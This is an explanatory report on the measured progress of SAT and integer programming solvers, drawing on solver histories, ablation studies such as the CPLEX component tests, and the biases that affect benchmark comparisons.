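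All the Chaff runs in the paper's tables, on 453 formulas, add up to about 76 minutes on one 336 MHz processor, so one complete test of a good version took little computing even by 2001 standards. Testing the older solvers took much longer, and the team gave up on some of those runs "for lack of hope and limited compute cycles". The team does not report how many versions of Chaff it tried.

### Restarts, clause scores and simplification

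Later solvers kept watched literals and rules like VSIDS, and improved almost everything else. Ryan's solver siege introduced blocking literals, which further reduced memory access. The solver stores one literal of the clause beside each watch, and if that literal is already true, it does not need to fetch the clause. MiniSat, which appeared in 2003, shortened learned clauses by removing unnecessary literals.

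Solvers also restart, abandoning all current decisions but keeping the learned clauses. Chaff could restart thousands of times on a hard formula, although its creators found that it often, "or at least sometimes", did about as well with restarts switched off. Restarts became more important after Rsat, the 2007 competition winner, combined very frequent restarts with phase saving, in which the solver stores the last value of each variable and tries it first. Work by Chanseok Oh in 2015 suggested that solvers should restart less often when a solution exists and more often when they have to prove that there is none, contrary to the earlier belief that restarts mainly help to find solutions. Because it is not known in advance whether a solution exists, the MapleSAT solver that won in 2016 alternated between the two policies.

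A solver that learns hundreds of thousands of clauses must delete most of them. Glucose, which won in 2011 and 2012, used a score called the literal block distance, or glue, to choose which to keep. The score is the number of different decision levels among the clause's literals, and lower is better. Clause 8 in the example above had literals from levels 2 and 4 when the solver learned it, so its score was 2.

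Another line of work simplifies the formula itself. If a formula contains (x or y), for example, the clause (x or y or z) is redundant and the solver can delete it. SatELite deleted such clauses and also eliminated variables, and it ran before MiniSat in the combination that won in 2005. Starting with PrecoSAT in 2009, solvers also simplified the formula during the search, which researchers call inprocessing. According to Biere and colleagues, deciding when and for how long to run each simplification is important and difficult.

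Kissat, the winner in 2020, uses fewer of these techniques than its predecessor CaDiCaL but applies them more aggressively. Both solvers also borrow from local search, which starts from a complete assignment and changes it step by step. Modified versions of Kissat won in 2021 and 2022. The 2023 winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, adds new variables to a formula to express the same constraints with fewer clauses.

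### Thirty years of solvers on one kind of machine

In *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) extended their SAT Museum to 34 solvers and seven competition sets, again allowing 5,000 seconds per instance on identical machines. The table shows how many instances each of ten of these solvers solved. The last column totals all seven sets, so an instance in two sets counts twice.

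| Solver | Main addition | 2002 set (100) | 2011 set (300) | 2020 set (400) | 2023 set (400) | All seven sets (2,400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 (1992) | DPLL without learning | 2 | 19 | 24 | 51 | 184 |
| Grasp (1997) | clause learning | 3 | 35 | 14 | 15 | 94 |
| Chaff (2001) | watched literals, VSIDS | 32 | 103 | 24 | 87 | 376 |
| MiniSat (2005) | shorter learned clauses | 61 | 153 | 88 | 110 | 821 |
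| MiniSat (2008) | built-in preprocessing | 67 | 193 | 112 | 141 | 1,065 |
| Glucose (2012) | glue score | 71 | 213 | 139 | 156 | 1,157 |
| MapleSAT (2016) | alternating restart policies | 74 | 217 | 179 | 181 | 1,333 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | values guided by earlier progress | 76 | 229 | 228 | 256 | 1,542 |
| Kissat (2022) | more aggressive random walks | 80 | 249 | 277 | 232 | 1,665 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL (2023) | added variables | 79 | 235 | 254 | 285 | 1,646 |

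Grasp solved fewer instances in total than Boehm1, a DPLL solver that won a competition in 1992. Grasp was ahead on the 2002 and 2011 sets but behind on all five later ones. The later sets contain much larger formulas than Grasp's creators had in mind, and both its propagation and its decision rule required a lot of computation. On formulas of that size, clause learning seems to have needed Chaff's engineering to improve performance.

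The table cannot show what each technique contributed, because every new solver changed several things at once. An ablation, which compares a solver with and without one component, would be better evidence. Biere and colleagues ran no ablations and left open whether all the techniques in modern solvers are useful.

Two solvers in the results of Biere and colleagues come close to an ablation of preprocessing. MiniSat with SatELite as a preprocessor won the 2005 competition, which MiniSat also entered alone. On the seven sets, MiniSat alone solved 821 instances and the combination solved 814. The combination was ahead by 13 on the 2022 set and behind by 23 on the 2021 set. BerkMin, the best of the solvers from 2003 and earlier, solved 476. They associate the introduction of preprocessing with one of the large jumps in performance, but most of that jump was already present in MiniSat without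 a preprocessor. Preprocessing may still be useful, since later versions were better and newer solvers may depend on it more.

Testing came to require much more computation over the same period. On the 2022 set, the 2022 version of Kissat spent 243,481 seconds on the 281 instances it solved and reached the time limit on the other 119. The whole test took almost ten days of processor time, compared with 76 minutes for all the Chaff runs in the 2001 tables. On the 512 processor cores that Biere and colleagues had, it takes less than an hour and a half. A developer with a single computer would have to use fewer instances or shorter time limits, which would make small improvements harder to detect.

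### Timings of individual problems

The SAT Museum counts solved instances, so it does not give a speedup factor. The largest speedups come from timings that Marques-Silva collected and Grace reprinted. On the problem bf1355-638, the 1994 solver Posit took 311 seconds and Grasp took 0.02, a ratio of more than 15,000. But Marques-Silva chose some of these problems to illustrate fast progress, and it is unclear which computers the solvers ran on. An earlier list from the same source gives 1,805 seconds as the best 1994 time on bf1355-638, almost six times Posit's 311.

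The same timings show much less progress after 2003. MiniSat from 2003 and PicoSAT from 2008 each solved seven of nine problems. PicoSAT was faster on the three hardest, by at most a factor of 2.5, and slower on the other four, each of which it solved in less than a second. PicoSAT was probably not the best solver of its time, though. In the SAT Museum, its 2007 version solved 637 instances, while the 2008 version of MiniSat solved 1,065.

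Grace also calculated rates of improvement from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 competitions, using 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions and that at least one solver had solved. Grace compared each problem's fastest time in one competition with its fastest time in the next. On average, the later time was 75 percent of the earlier one between 2007 and 2009, a reduction of 13 percent a year, and 41 percent between 2009 and 2011, a reduction of 36 percent a year.

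The first figure, 13 percent a year, is the better measure of software progress because the organisers used the same hardware in 2007 and 2009. At that rate, running time halves in about five years. In 2011 they switched to newer processors with a slightly lower clock speed but four times as much cache, which may well have helped because solvers spend much of their time waiting for memory. Over both periods together, running time fell by 19 percent a year. For randomly generated problems it fell by between 12 and 29 percent a year, depending on whether Grace compared the easier or the harder ones. The report's summary gives a range of 5 to 15 percent, which is lower than in these tables.

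Solvers improved faster on hard problems, by 24 percent a year on those that initially took more than 100 seconds, compared with 9 percent on those that took less than one second. Grace's method leaves out problems that no solver could finish in the earlier competition, and new methods may matter most for these. In the SAT Museum, Rsat, the 2007 winner, solved 761 instances, and the Glucose version that won in 2011 solved 1,154, about half again as many. This is compatible with Grace's modest rates because the count includes instances that became solvable for the first time.

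### Has progress stalled?

Marques-Silva in 2019 and Sakallah in 2023 argued that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in nearly two decades. They had created Grasp, so they had good reason to compare later work with the arrival of clause learning. Biere and colleagues set up the SAT Museum partly to refute them, and concluded that solvers "are getting faster and faster".

The SAT Museum shows that solver performance kept improving after Chaff. On the same machines, BerkMin from 2003 solved 476 of the 2,400 instances and Kissat from 2022 solved 1,665. Newer solvers also did better on the 2002 set, which their developers are unlikely to have used for tuning. But Biere and colleagues describe progress in most years as rather slow, with a jump every three to five years. No later technique displaced clause learning, and the winners of 2020 to 2023 are all CDCL solvers with many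 additions. The results in the table are therefore consistent with the view that there has been no breakthrough since Chaff, if "breakthrough" is reserved for a new basic method.

The most recent gains are the least certain. The 2022 winner solved six more instances than the 2021 winner on the 2021 set, which the 2022 solver's developers could use for testing, but three fewer on the 2022 set, which they had not seen. SBVA-CaDiCaL solved 53 more instances than the 2022 winner on the 2023 set but fewer on all six earlier sets. Competitors submit some of the instances, and Biere and colleagues suspect that several teams in 2023 submitted problems that suited their new techniques. All four researchers have a stake in the competition as organisers or entrants and acknowledge an interest in showing progress, but they raise some of the best objections to their own evidence.

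Progress on competition instances does not always carry over to other uses. *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2008) lists applications from hardware checking to planning and bioinformatics, and many programs call a SAT solver repeatedly on slightly different formulas. Stepan Kochemazov, Alexey Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested the competition winners of 2016 to 2020 in this way on MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. Biere and colleagues report that the winners showed no improvement over the much older MiniSat in these tests, except on two families of problems. But CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin in another repeated use, finding the variables that have the same value in every solution.

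## The components of an integer programming solver and what each contributes

Modern SAT solvers are built around clause learning, and most later techniques support it. An integer programming solver is a looser collection of parts built around branch and bound. Its developers can switch off many of these parts one at a time to measure what each contributes. Biere and colleagues did not attempt this for SAT.

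A small problem can show how the parts work. The goal is to maximize x + y, where 2x + 2y is at most 3 and x and y are each 0 or 1. Setting both to 1 would break the limit, so the best value is 1, from either (1, 0) or (0, 1).

### From presolve to conflict analysis

The open-source solver HiGHS starts with presolve, which simplifies the problem, and then works on the root node, which is the whole problem before HiGHS splits it into cases. It then repeatedly picks an open node (a case it has not yet settled), solves that node's linear program, adds cuts, runs heuristics and dives deeper into the search tree (Turner, *A parallel MIP solver for HiGHS!*, 2026).

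Some presolve reductions make the problem smaller. If a company wants to minimise cost, and increasing some variable only adds cost and uses up limited resources, the solver can fix that variable at its lowest value. Berthold (2024) calls this dual fixing. Other reductions bring the linear program closer to the whole-number problem, and Gurobi's developers consider this the more important effect (Achterberg, Bixby and colleagues, in *Presolve Reductions in Mixed Integer Programming*). Suppose a warehouse can send up to 10 tonnes to each of three shops, but only if the company opens it. The model might limit the three deliveries to a total of 30y, where y is 1 if the warehouse opens and 0 if not. The linear program then allows a delivery of 10 tonnes to one shop with y = 1/3, which counts only a third of the cost of opening the warehouse. If presolve derives the tighter limit that each delivery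 is at most 10y, that delivery requires y to be 1.

Presolve also includes probing, which sets a variable to 0 and then to 1 and works out what each value implies. In the small problem, x = 1 leaves 2y at most 1, so y must be 0. Alternatively, presolve can halve the constraint to get x + y ≤ 1.5, then round 1.5 down to 1 because x + y is a whole number. Both methods give x + y ≤ 1, which is enough to solve the problem. We now assume that presolve is off, to show what the other parts do.

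The solver next drops the whole-number rule and solves the resulting linear program, called the LP relaxation. Its best value is 1.5, at (1, 0.5) or (0.5, 1), so no whole-number solution can have a value above 1.5.

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra constraint that removes the fractional solution without removing any whole-number solution. Ralph Gomory's method derives one from the equations of the solved linear program. Let s = 3 − 2x − 2y be the unused part of the limit. Halving this equation and rearranging it gives

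x + y + s/2 = 1.5

Since x and y are whole numbers, s/2 must be 0.5 or 1.5. So s is at least 1, and x + y ≤ 1. The point (1, 0.5) has s = 0, so the cut removes it. The best corners of the new linear program are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the solver finishes without branching. Another type of cut, the knapsack cover, gives the same inequality by a different argument. Setting both x and y to 1 would use 4 units when the limit is 3, so at least one of them must be 0.

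Primal heuristics look for good whole-number solutions without guaranteeing the best one. Here, rounding (1, 0.5) down gives (1, 0). The best solution found so far is called the incumbent, and the solver can discard any node whose LP bound is no better. Some heuristics come from SAT, and *Presolve heuristics in HiGHS* (Spoorendonk, 2026) describes several that change one variable at a time and give more weight to constraints that stay violated.

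Without cuts or other shortcuts, the solver has to branch. From (1, 0.5) it tries y = 0, which gives (1, 0), and y = 1, which gives x = 0.5. It splits the second case into x = 0, which gives (0, 1), and x = 1, which breaks the limit. That takes five linear programs, compared with two when it uses the cut.

On large problems, the choice of branching variable strongly affects performance. *Progress in Academic Computational Integer Programming* (Koch, Martin and Pfetsch, 2016) describes how the rules for making it developed. The obvious rule, which picks the variable whose value is furthest from a whole number, does no better than random choice. Strong branching, from the 1990s, tests candidates by solving linear programs for both of their branches. It produces the smallest trees but is slow. Pseudo-costs, from the 1970s, estimate a variable's effect from earlier branchings, so they have no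 data at the top of the tree, where the choice matters most. Reliability branching (2005) uses strong branching until these estimates are good enough.

The solver can also tighten the limits on variables at each node, much as a SAT solver does in unit propagation. Once y is set to 1, the constraint requires 2x ≤ 1, so x must be 0 and the solver doesn't need the second split. When a node turns out to have no solution, conflict analysis records the cause as a new constraint, like a learned clause in SAT. Tobias Achterberg brought this technique into SCIP, an academic solver. In the small problem, x = 1 and y = 1 conflict, so the recorded constraint is again x + y ≤ 1.

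### Running a fair ablation

A fair ablation changes only the component being tested, but running times also vary for unrelated reasons. The small problem, for example, has two equally good LP solutions, and in a larger problem the choice of which such solution the LP code returns can lead to a very different search. *Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering* (2026), a study of this effect in SCIP, therefore pairs its runs by instance and random seed. The study uses 20 instances to choose its settings, which are then fixed for tests on 130 others.

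Measuring small effects also requires many test models. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch say several hundred or more, citing Achterberg and Roland Wunderling's 2013 analysis of CPLEX, a commercial solver.

Developers often report results separately for harder models, and the way they choose those models can bias the comparison. Suppose two equally good solvers each take either 50 or 200 seconds on every model, at random. If a developer selects the models on which solver A took more than 100 seconds, A's time is always 200 seconds while B's geometric mean is 100, so B looks twice as fast. Selecting models by the slower of the two solvers' times removes this bias, because it also includes the models on which only B was slow. GAMS (2014), a maker of optimisation software, selected models this way and compared geometric means in its own component tests.

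Choosing test models by the old version's solving time alone favours the new version, and this bias affects published figures. Koch and colleagues report that CPLEX 8.0 (2002) was about 12 times as fast as CPLEX 5.0 (1997) on 758 models, but 528 times as fast on the models that took CPLEX 5.0 more than 27 hours. New methods probably do help most on hard problems, so the bias probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

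A fair report of a component's contribution also includes how many models it affects. IBM (2020) tested an improved restart rule for CPLEX that cut solving time by 12 percent on the 7 percent of models it affected. The average saving over all models was less than 1 percent, too small to detect on a few dozen problems. IBM's test set had 5,118 models, with a limit of 10,000 seconds each. The new version of CPLEX ran out of time on 37 of them, and those runs alone took more than four days of machine time. Finding small gains in a mature solver therefore takes a lot of computing during development, even if the idea behind each gain is simple.

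### Measured contributions

In 2004, CPLEX and Gurobi founder Robert Bixby and four colleagues published the best-known study of solver components, using CPLEX 8 on 106 models. *The Ongoing Story of Gomory Cuts* (Cornuéjols, 2012) reproduces their results. Each component's factor is how many times slower the solver became, on average, without it.

| Component switched off | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| All cutting planes | 54 |
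| Presolve | 11 |
| Variable selection | 3 |
| Heuristics | 1.5 |

They also switched off each of the eight types of cut separately.

| Type of cut switched off | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Gomory mixed-integer | 2.5 |
| Mixed-integer rounding | 1.8 |
| Knapsack cover | 1.4 |
| Flow cover and implied bounds (each) | 1.2 |
| Path | 1.04 |
| Clique and GUB cover (each) | 1.02 |

Cuts contribute far more than the other components in this test, but its 106 models are few by later standards, and the smallest factors in the second table could easily be noise.

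The factor of 11 for presolve is close to the tenfold reduction in running time that course slides from CO@Work (2009) describe as typical. Achterberg, Bixby and colleagues (2014) found surprisingly few papers on presolve, given its importance. One reason may be that no single presolve technique is impressive. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) sums up presolve as "numerous small ideas". A recent one is probing on cliques, which are sets of 0-or-1 variables of which at most one can be 1. *Clique Probing for Mixed-Integer Programs* (2025) reports that it improved SCIP by 3 percent on models that contain cliques. About 80 independent improvements of that size would multiply to a factor of 11.

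The average also hides extreme cases. Bixby describes a customer's model with only 51 variables on which branch and bound made no progress in 1.4 days and 32 million nodes. The cause is easier to see in a smaller version, maximizing x + y subject to 2x + 2y ≤ 1, where x and y can be any integers, including negative ones. The linear program gives 0.5, and the solver can still reach 0.5 after any number of branches by raising one variable and lowering the other, so branch and bound never finishes. Presolve divides the constraint by 2 and rounds it to x + y ≤ 0, which solves the problem. For a model like this, the measured slowdown from switching off presolve depends only on the time limit.

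Heuristics have the smallest factor in the CPLEX study, partly because the study measured running time. Many users want a good solution soon and do not wait for a proof that it is the best. The primal integral measures how quickly a solver finds good solutions by adding up, over time, the gap between the incumbent and the best known solution. Suppose the gap is 100 percent for the first 60 seconds of a 600-second run and 10 percent after that. The total is 60 + 54 = 114. Finding the same solution after 30 seconds would reduce the total by 24 percent, to 87, even if the solver ended the run no closer to a proof.

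Spoorendonk added four published heuristics to HiGHS and tested them on 233 models for 600 seconds each. The primal integral improved by 23.7 percent overall, but by 12.9 percent on the models not used for tuning, which is the better guide to new problems. The new version found a solution on four models where the old one found none, and the reverse was true of one model.

Ablations of other recent solvers show mostly modest effects. *State-of-the-art Methods for Pseudo-Boolean Solving with SCIP* (2025) tested two components on problems in which every variable is 0 or 1. Without a new form of conflict analysis, SCIP solved 8 fewer instances and was only 2 percent slower on the 374 where the search changed. SCIP already had several other forms of conflict analysis, so a new one had less to add. The other component, symmetry handling, avoids searching cases that are mirror images of each other,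 such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the small problem. Without it, SCIP solved 13 fewer instances and was 35 percent slower on the 213 affected.

*Using a MIP Solver as a PDHG-Based MIP Heuristic* (2026) reports a cumulative test that switched off Gurobi features one by one, leaving each off for the rest of the test. On 87 models, the average gap to the best solution rose from 1.1 to 3.8 percent. This design reliably measures the features' combined effect, but the share credited to each depends on the order, as the shares of hardware and software did in the Time Leap Challenge.

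### Why the factors cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the four factors in the CPLEX study gives 54 × 11 × 3 × 1.5, or about 2,700. This product does not equal the speedup of CPLEX 8 over a solver without these components, because components can have overlapping effects or depend on one another. The table shows two hypothetical cases with components A and B.

| | Both on | A off | B off | Both off | Product of the two factors | True combined factor |
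|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s | 10 s | 1 | 10 |
| A and B work only together | 1 s | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s | 100 | 10 |

The small problem contains both cases. Presolve, two types of cut and conflict analysis can each produce x + y ≤ 1, so removing any one of them may make almost no difference. If none of them is available, the solver can still stop early, but only if a heuristic finds (1, 0) and the solver also uses the fact that x + y must be a whole number to lower the bound from 1.5 to 1.

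In the two CPLEX tables, the factors for the eight types of cut multiply to only about 9.8, but switching off all cuts at once slowed the solver by a factor of 54. When one type is missing, the others evidently replace much of its contribution. Cornuéjols points out that mixed-integer rounding cuts are another form of Gomory's cuts, so the factor of 2.5 probably understates what Gomory's idea contributed.

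Heuristics can replace one another even more completely. Scylla, one of the four that Spoorendonk added, found solutions on 129 models when it ran alone but supplied no accepted solutions in complete runs of HiGHS. Part of the difference may come from its unlimited budget in the solo runs. Spoorendonk switched it off by default.

An ablation measures how much a finished solver relies on a component, which can differ from how much the component improved the solver when it was first added. The speedup of 12 between CPLEX 5.0 and 8.0 is far below 2,700, although the test sets differ. One reason for the gap is that CPLEX 5.0 already had more than basic branch and bound. Commercial codes had used good rules for choosing variables since the 1970s, so much of the factor of 3 for variable selection was not new.

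### The revival of Gomory's cuts

The most valuable type of cut in the CPLEX study was already about 40 years old when it was added to the solver. Gomory found the original method in late 1957 and programmed it on a machine that held 120 instructions at a time, enough for problems with four or five variables. A larger program in 1958 solved most problems quickly, but "one went on and on". In 1960 Gomory extended the method to problems in which only some variables must be whole numbers. In 1963 he described these mixed-integer cuts as "almost completely computationally untested".

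Cornuéjols recounts that they remained so for three decades, while textbooks called cutting planes elegant but unsuccessful. Manfred Padberg and Giovanni Rinaldi, who had solved large travelling salesman problems with specialised cuts, thought combining the classical cuts with tree search was out of the question for large problems. One objection was that a cut from one node is guaranteed to hold only in the part of the tree below it. Righini writes in *Gomory cuts in branch-and-cut algorithms* that this was long regarded as a main obstacle.

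In 1993 Cornuéjols persuaded a doctoral student, Sebastian Ceria, to try the mixed-integer cuts on MIPLIB, a public collection of test problems. Branch and bound solved 55 percent of the instances alone and 86 percent with the cuts. On instances that both versions solved, the cuts usually saved time, in a couple of cases by a factor of 10 or more. The paper appeared in 1996, after one referee wrote that it contained "nothing new" and another distrusted the results enough to ask for the code.

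Commercial solvers followed within a few years. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, dates the change to CPLEX 6.5 in 1998, when its developers set out to include as much as they could of thirty years of unused theory. That version was more than 10 times as fast as the one before, the largest jump in Bixby's tests. Gomory's cuts were only part of the change. The new generation of solvers also had other cuts, more presolve and a dozen heuristics at the root node.

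New mathematics explains little of the revival of Gomory cuts. *Gomory cuts revisited* (Balas, Ceria and colleagues, 1996) did contain some, a simple procedure for making cuts from one node valid elsewhere in the tree, but Cornuéjols doesn't include it among the main reasons for the team's success. Two of those reasons are design choices that programmers could have tried much earlier. The team added all the cuts from a solved linear program at once, where Gomory had added one, and combined cuts with branching instead of relying on cuts alone.

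The remaining reason is that LP solvers had become more stable. Stability matters because a solver calculates each cut from the previous LP solution, with its rounding errors, and adds the cut to the next linear program. If the errors grow, a cut can remove the true best solution. Cornuéjols notes that this still happened occasionally in 2012, despite extra safeguards. LP codes had also become easier to build on. The strongest codes of the 1970s were closed systems, which Bixby calls a serious hindrance to research in integer programming. CPLEX, in contrast, came as a library that other programs could call.

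Faster machines are a weaker explanation. They cannot account for the gap between 55 and 86 percent, since both methods ran on 1990s computers. Researchers had also used modified commercial codes of the time in 1983 and 1987 to show that other kinds of cut worked on real problems. Gomory's first computer was clearly too small for a serious test, but those of the 1980s probably were not. Most likely, better LP codes made Gomory's cuts practical by about 1990, and simple design choices and an experiment that a doctoral student could run then showed their value. This final step needed little development compute, but it depended on LP codes that had taken some forty years to develop.

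A direct test would run the 1996 method with an LP code from about 1980, on both old and new machines. Finding the software could be the hardest part. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch looked into repeating experiments from 1998 with SIP, the predecessor of SCIP. They still had the source code and a suitable computer, but SIP needed CPLEX 5.0 to solve its linear programs. Every licence had expired, and IBM, which by then owned CPLEX, was unwilling to release the old code because of the legal work involved.

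## Measured speedups of linear and integer programming solvers since the 1980s

Comparing versions of a solver can show how much it improved over the years, which ablations cannot. Koch and colleagues list five early studies of this kind, all on CPLEX: three by Bixby and colleagues, one by Achterberg and Wunderling, and one by Andrea Lodi. The last row of the table comes from *MIPLIB 2010*, by Koch, Achterberg and colleagues, which introduced a new edition of the MIPLIB problem collection. The factors are for software alone.

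| Study | Period | Solver | Test set | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby | 1987–2001 | CPLEX (LP) | linear programs | about 1,000 |
| Bixby | 1997–2001 | CPLEX (LP) | 677 models | 2.3 |
| Bixby and colleagues | 1997–2002 | CPLEX 5.0 to 8.0 (MIP) | 758 models | 12 |
| Achterberg and Wunderling | 2002–2012 | CPLEX 8.0 to 12.5 (MIP) | 2,928 models | 4.7 |
| Lodi | 1991–2007 | CPLEX 1.2 to 11.0 (MIP) | 1,734 models | 68 |
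| Koch, Achterberg and colleagues | 1991–2010 | CPLEX 1.2 to 12.2 (MIP) | 1,852 models | 55,000 |

Bixby estimated that machines had also become about 1,000 times faster, so with both gains, a linear program that once took a year now took about 30 seconds. LP software was improving more slowly by the end of that period. It had an average 2.3-fold speedup from 1997 to 2001, although the speedup exceeded 20-fold for models with more than 500,000 constraints.

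The last two rows start from the same version of CPLEX and end three years apart, yet they differ by a factor of about 800. Three years of development cannot explain that, because Achterberg and Wunderling measured a factor of less than 5 over a decade that includes those years. (Their figure is somewhat too low, since the old version reached the time limit on 732 models and the new one on 87.)

Timeouts probably explain much of the difference. Lodi allowed 30,000 seconds per model. On a set of 1,852 models, CPLEX 1.2 solved 15 percent within that limit and CPLEX 11.0 solved 67 percent. The limit caps the recorded speedup, and a model that times out on both versions records a speedup of 1. A figure like 55,000 can come from multiplying the speedups between successive versions, each measured on models that were neither trivial nor too hard to solve at the time. That method avoids the timeouts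 but assumes that a speedup on one set of models also applies to another.

The 55,000-fold speedup is also a vendor's own figure, from an internal test set. Koch, Achterberg and colleagues combined it with the speedup from faster machines to estimate that MIP solving had become about 100 million times faster in 20 years. This implies that hardware contributed a factor of about 1,800, and that software accounted for 59 percent of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale.

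### Solvers of 2001 and 2020 on one machine

The 2022 study by Koch and colleagues compares an old and a new virtual best solver, each combining solvers from several vendors. It combines them because earlier tests had shown that the three main commercial solvers took about the same time on average but differed by a factor of up to 1,000 on individual problems. For MIP, the old virtual solver combines CPLEX 7.0 (2000) and Xpress 14.10 (2002), and the new one combines CPLEX 12.10 (2019), Gurobi 9.0 (2020) and Xpress 8.11 (2020). For LP, both also include MOSEK, and the new one includes COPT, a Chinese solver first released in 2019.

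Koch and colleagues measured the hardware speedup on 33 linear programs and also on 16 network flow problems, which they solved with CPLEX's network simplex code. The 2000 and 2019 versions of this code take the same number of steps and run equally fast on the same machine. The old version took an average of 1,146 seconds on the Pentium III and 56 seconds on the modern desktop, a speedup of just over 20 times. When other work kept the modern machine's cores busy, the average time rose to 121 seconds and the speedup fell to about 9 times. The usual figure of 20 therefore applies to one program running on an otherwise idle computer.

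To measure the software gain, Koch and colleagues ran old and new solvers on the modern machine for up to 24 hours per problem. Both old and new solvers finished 56 of 60 linear programs (LP) and 105 of 339 integer programs (MIP). On these problems, the new solvers were about 9 times faster for LP and 50 times faster for MIP. The MIP speedup equals a gain of 22 percent a year. Multiplying by the hardware factor gives total speedups of about 180 for LP and 1,000 for MIP. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for 42 percent of the LP gain and 57 percent of the MIP gain, which is close to Grace's finding of rough parity between hardware and software.

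Some of this software gain comes from adapting solvers to newer hardware. The old MIP solvers use one processor core, while the study ran the new ones with both one thread and eight and counted the faster result. The new solvers can also use more than 4 GB of memory. Running them on the Pentium III would show how much of the factor of 50 remains on that machine, but current versions do not run on 32-bit computers. The study therefore lacks one of the four combinations of old and new solvers and computers needed for a full time-leap experiment.

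The contributions of hardware and software can be hard to separate for very large linear programs. One such program, zib03, has 29 million variables and needs about 256 GB of memory. In 2009, CPLEX took 139 days to solve it on a machine with too little memory, keeping data on disk instead. About a decade later, modern software solved it in 16.5 hours on a machine with 88 cores and 2 TB of memory. The total speedup is about 200, but the software's share cannot be determined from these two runs.

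The averages also leave out the problems on which MIP solvers improved most. Of the 240 problems in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set, 149 could not be solved by any old solver within a day on the modern machine. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for these problems and solved 123 of them in under ten minutes each. Koch and colleagues considered it misleading to calculate a speedup factor from these results, because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed.

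Faster machines would not have helped the old solvers much. Only 14 problems took them between 2 and 24 hours, so a machine 12 times as fast would have let them solve only those 14 more within two hours. Koch and colleagues conclude that faster machines mostly shorten runs that would have finished anyway, and that making more problems solvable takes better algorithms. However, the test set favours this conclusion because of how its creators chose the problems.

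### From 37 to 8,125 on the same data

To calculate a single score for the whole benchmark set, researchers have to assign a time to unfinished runs. They usually count each one as the time limit or a multiple of it, such as twice the limit in the SAT Competition. Koch and colleagues calculated the "speedup" on MIPLIB 2017 under six such rules.

| An unfinished run counts as | One-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
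|---|---|---|
| the time limit | 37 | 335 |
| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

The averages are geometric means, so if the old solvers fail on 70 percent of the problems and the new ones on none, making the penalty ten times larger multiplies the old solvers' average by 10^0.7, or about 5, and leaves the new solvers' average unchanged. This factor is close to the steps in the right-hand column. A longer time limit has a similar effect because it adds as much as 23 hours to each failed run of the old solvers and very little to the new solvers' times.

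Koch and colleagues therefore prefer to report two numbers: a 50-fold speedup on problems that both old and new solvers can solve, and the 62 percent of benchmark problems that only the new solvers can solve. The 50-fold figure is more conservative because it covers only problems that a solver from about 2001 could finish.

### Choosing the problems and tuning to them

The 62 percent depends on the rules for admitting problems to the benchmark. Koch and colleagues explain that a problem qualified only if at least one solver finished it within four hours and at least half of the solvers needed ten seconds or more. These rules suit a comparison of solvers from 2017, but they favor modern solvers in a comparison with those from 2001, because they ensure that modern solvers can handle nearly every problem without ensuring the same for the old ones. The 2022 study also dropped the few problems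 that the new solvers could not finish in six hours.

A set of test problems fixed in advance gives fairer evidence. When MIPLIB 2003 appeared, a good solver on an ordinary PC could solve 22 of its 60 problems within an hour, and 35 had no known optimal solution. By the end of 2010, according to Koch, Achterberg and colleagues, such a solver could solve 41 within an hour, and 4 had no known optimal solution. This progress was also very fast, although some of it came from faster machines and methods designed for individual problems.

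Test collections are also biased in the other direction. They contain few models that nobody can solve yet, because people who build models learn what current solvers can handle and avoid the rest. Koch, Achterberg and colleagues warn that developers consequently tune solvers for models already known to be solvable. The team deliberately included harder models in its own collection, and 134 of the 361 problems were still unsolved when it was published.

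Developers can also tune a solver to the public test problems. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that vendors did a lot of this with MIPLIB 2010 and 2017, which may exaggerate progress. The study used each solver's default settings, which are probably better tuned in modern solvers. An expert in 2001 might have improved the old solvers' performance by adjusting their settings by hand. But modern solvers have more settings to adjust, so it is unclear whether old or new solvers would gain more from hand-tuning.

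Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University who has run independent benchmarks for over two decades, keeps some test problems secret to detect solvers tuned to the public ones. His LP results, updated in March 2026, cover 49 public and 16 hidden problems (Mittelmann 2019, *Benchmarking Optimization Software*). The solver XOPT took 4.15 times as long as COPT to find an optimal corner solution on the public problems and 6.63 times as long on all 65, so it must have done much worse on the hidden ones. For Huawei's solver OptVerse, the ratio rose from 1.45 to 1.76. Tuning is one explanation, but the hidden problems may instead be of a kind that suits COPT. The open-source solver SoPlex did relatively better when the hidden problems were included.

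Vendors have a commercial interest in these comparisons. At a 2018 conference, Gurobi advertised that its solver was 2.69 times as fast as CPLEX and 5.51 times as fast as Xpress, based on 99 of the 240 MIPLIB 2017 problems. Only the full set is a valid benchmark, and Mittelmann recounts that Gurobi apologised on the last day of the conference. IBM and FICO, which own CPLEX and Xpress, then had their results removed from all of Mittelmann's benchmarks. His *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* records that Gurobi withdrew in August 2024 and Alibaba's MindOpt in December 2024. Gurobi said it left because many of the test sets were too small and the administrators lacked the time and resources to check for over-tuning, especially by machine learning. Mittelmann's benchmarks, the best-known independent record, therefore no longer cover the three solvers that dominate the historical studies.

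### Reordered rows and columns

Reordering the constraints or variables of an integer program does not change the problem, but it can greatly change the running time, because the order can decide which of several equally good options the solver takes. Small rounding differences can also change the course of the search.

Koch and colleagues tested whether this variability had changed over 20 years. They made ten random reorderings of each problem that both the old and new solvers could solve, and scored how widely the number of search nodes varied, with 0 meaning no variation. The average score was 0.138 for the old solvers and 0.070 for the new ones on one thread, rising to 0.114 for the new ones on eight threads. Modern solvers seem more stable, although part of the improvement may come from taking the best of three MIP solvers instead of two.

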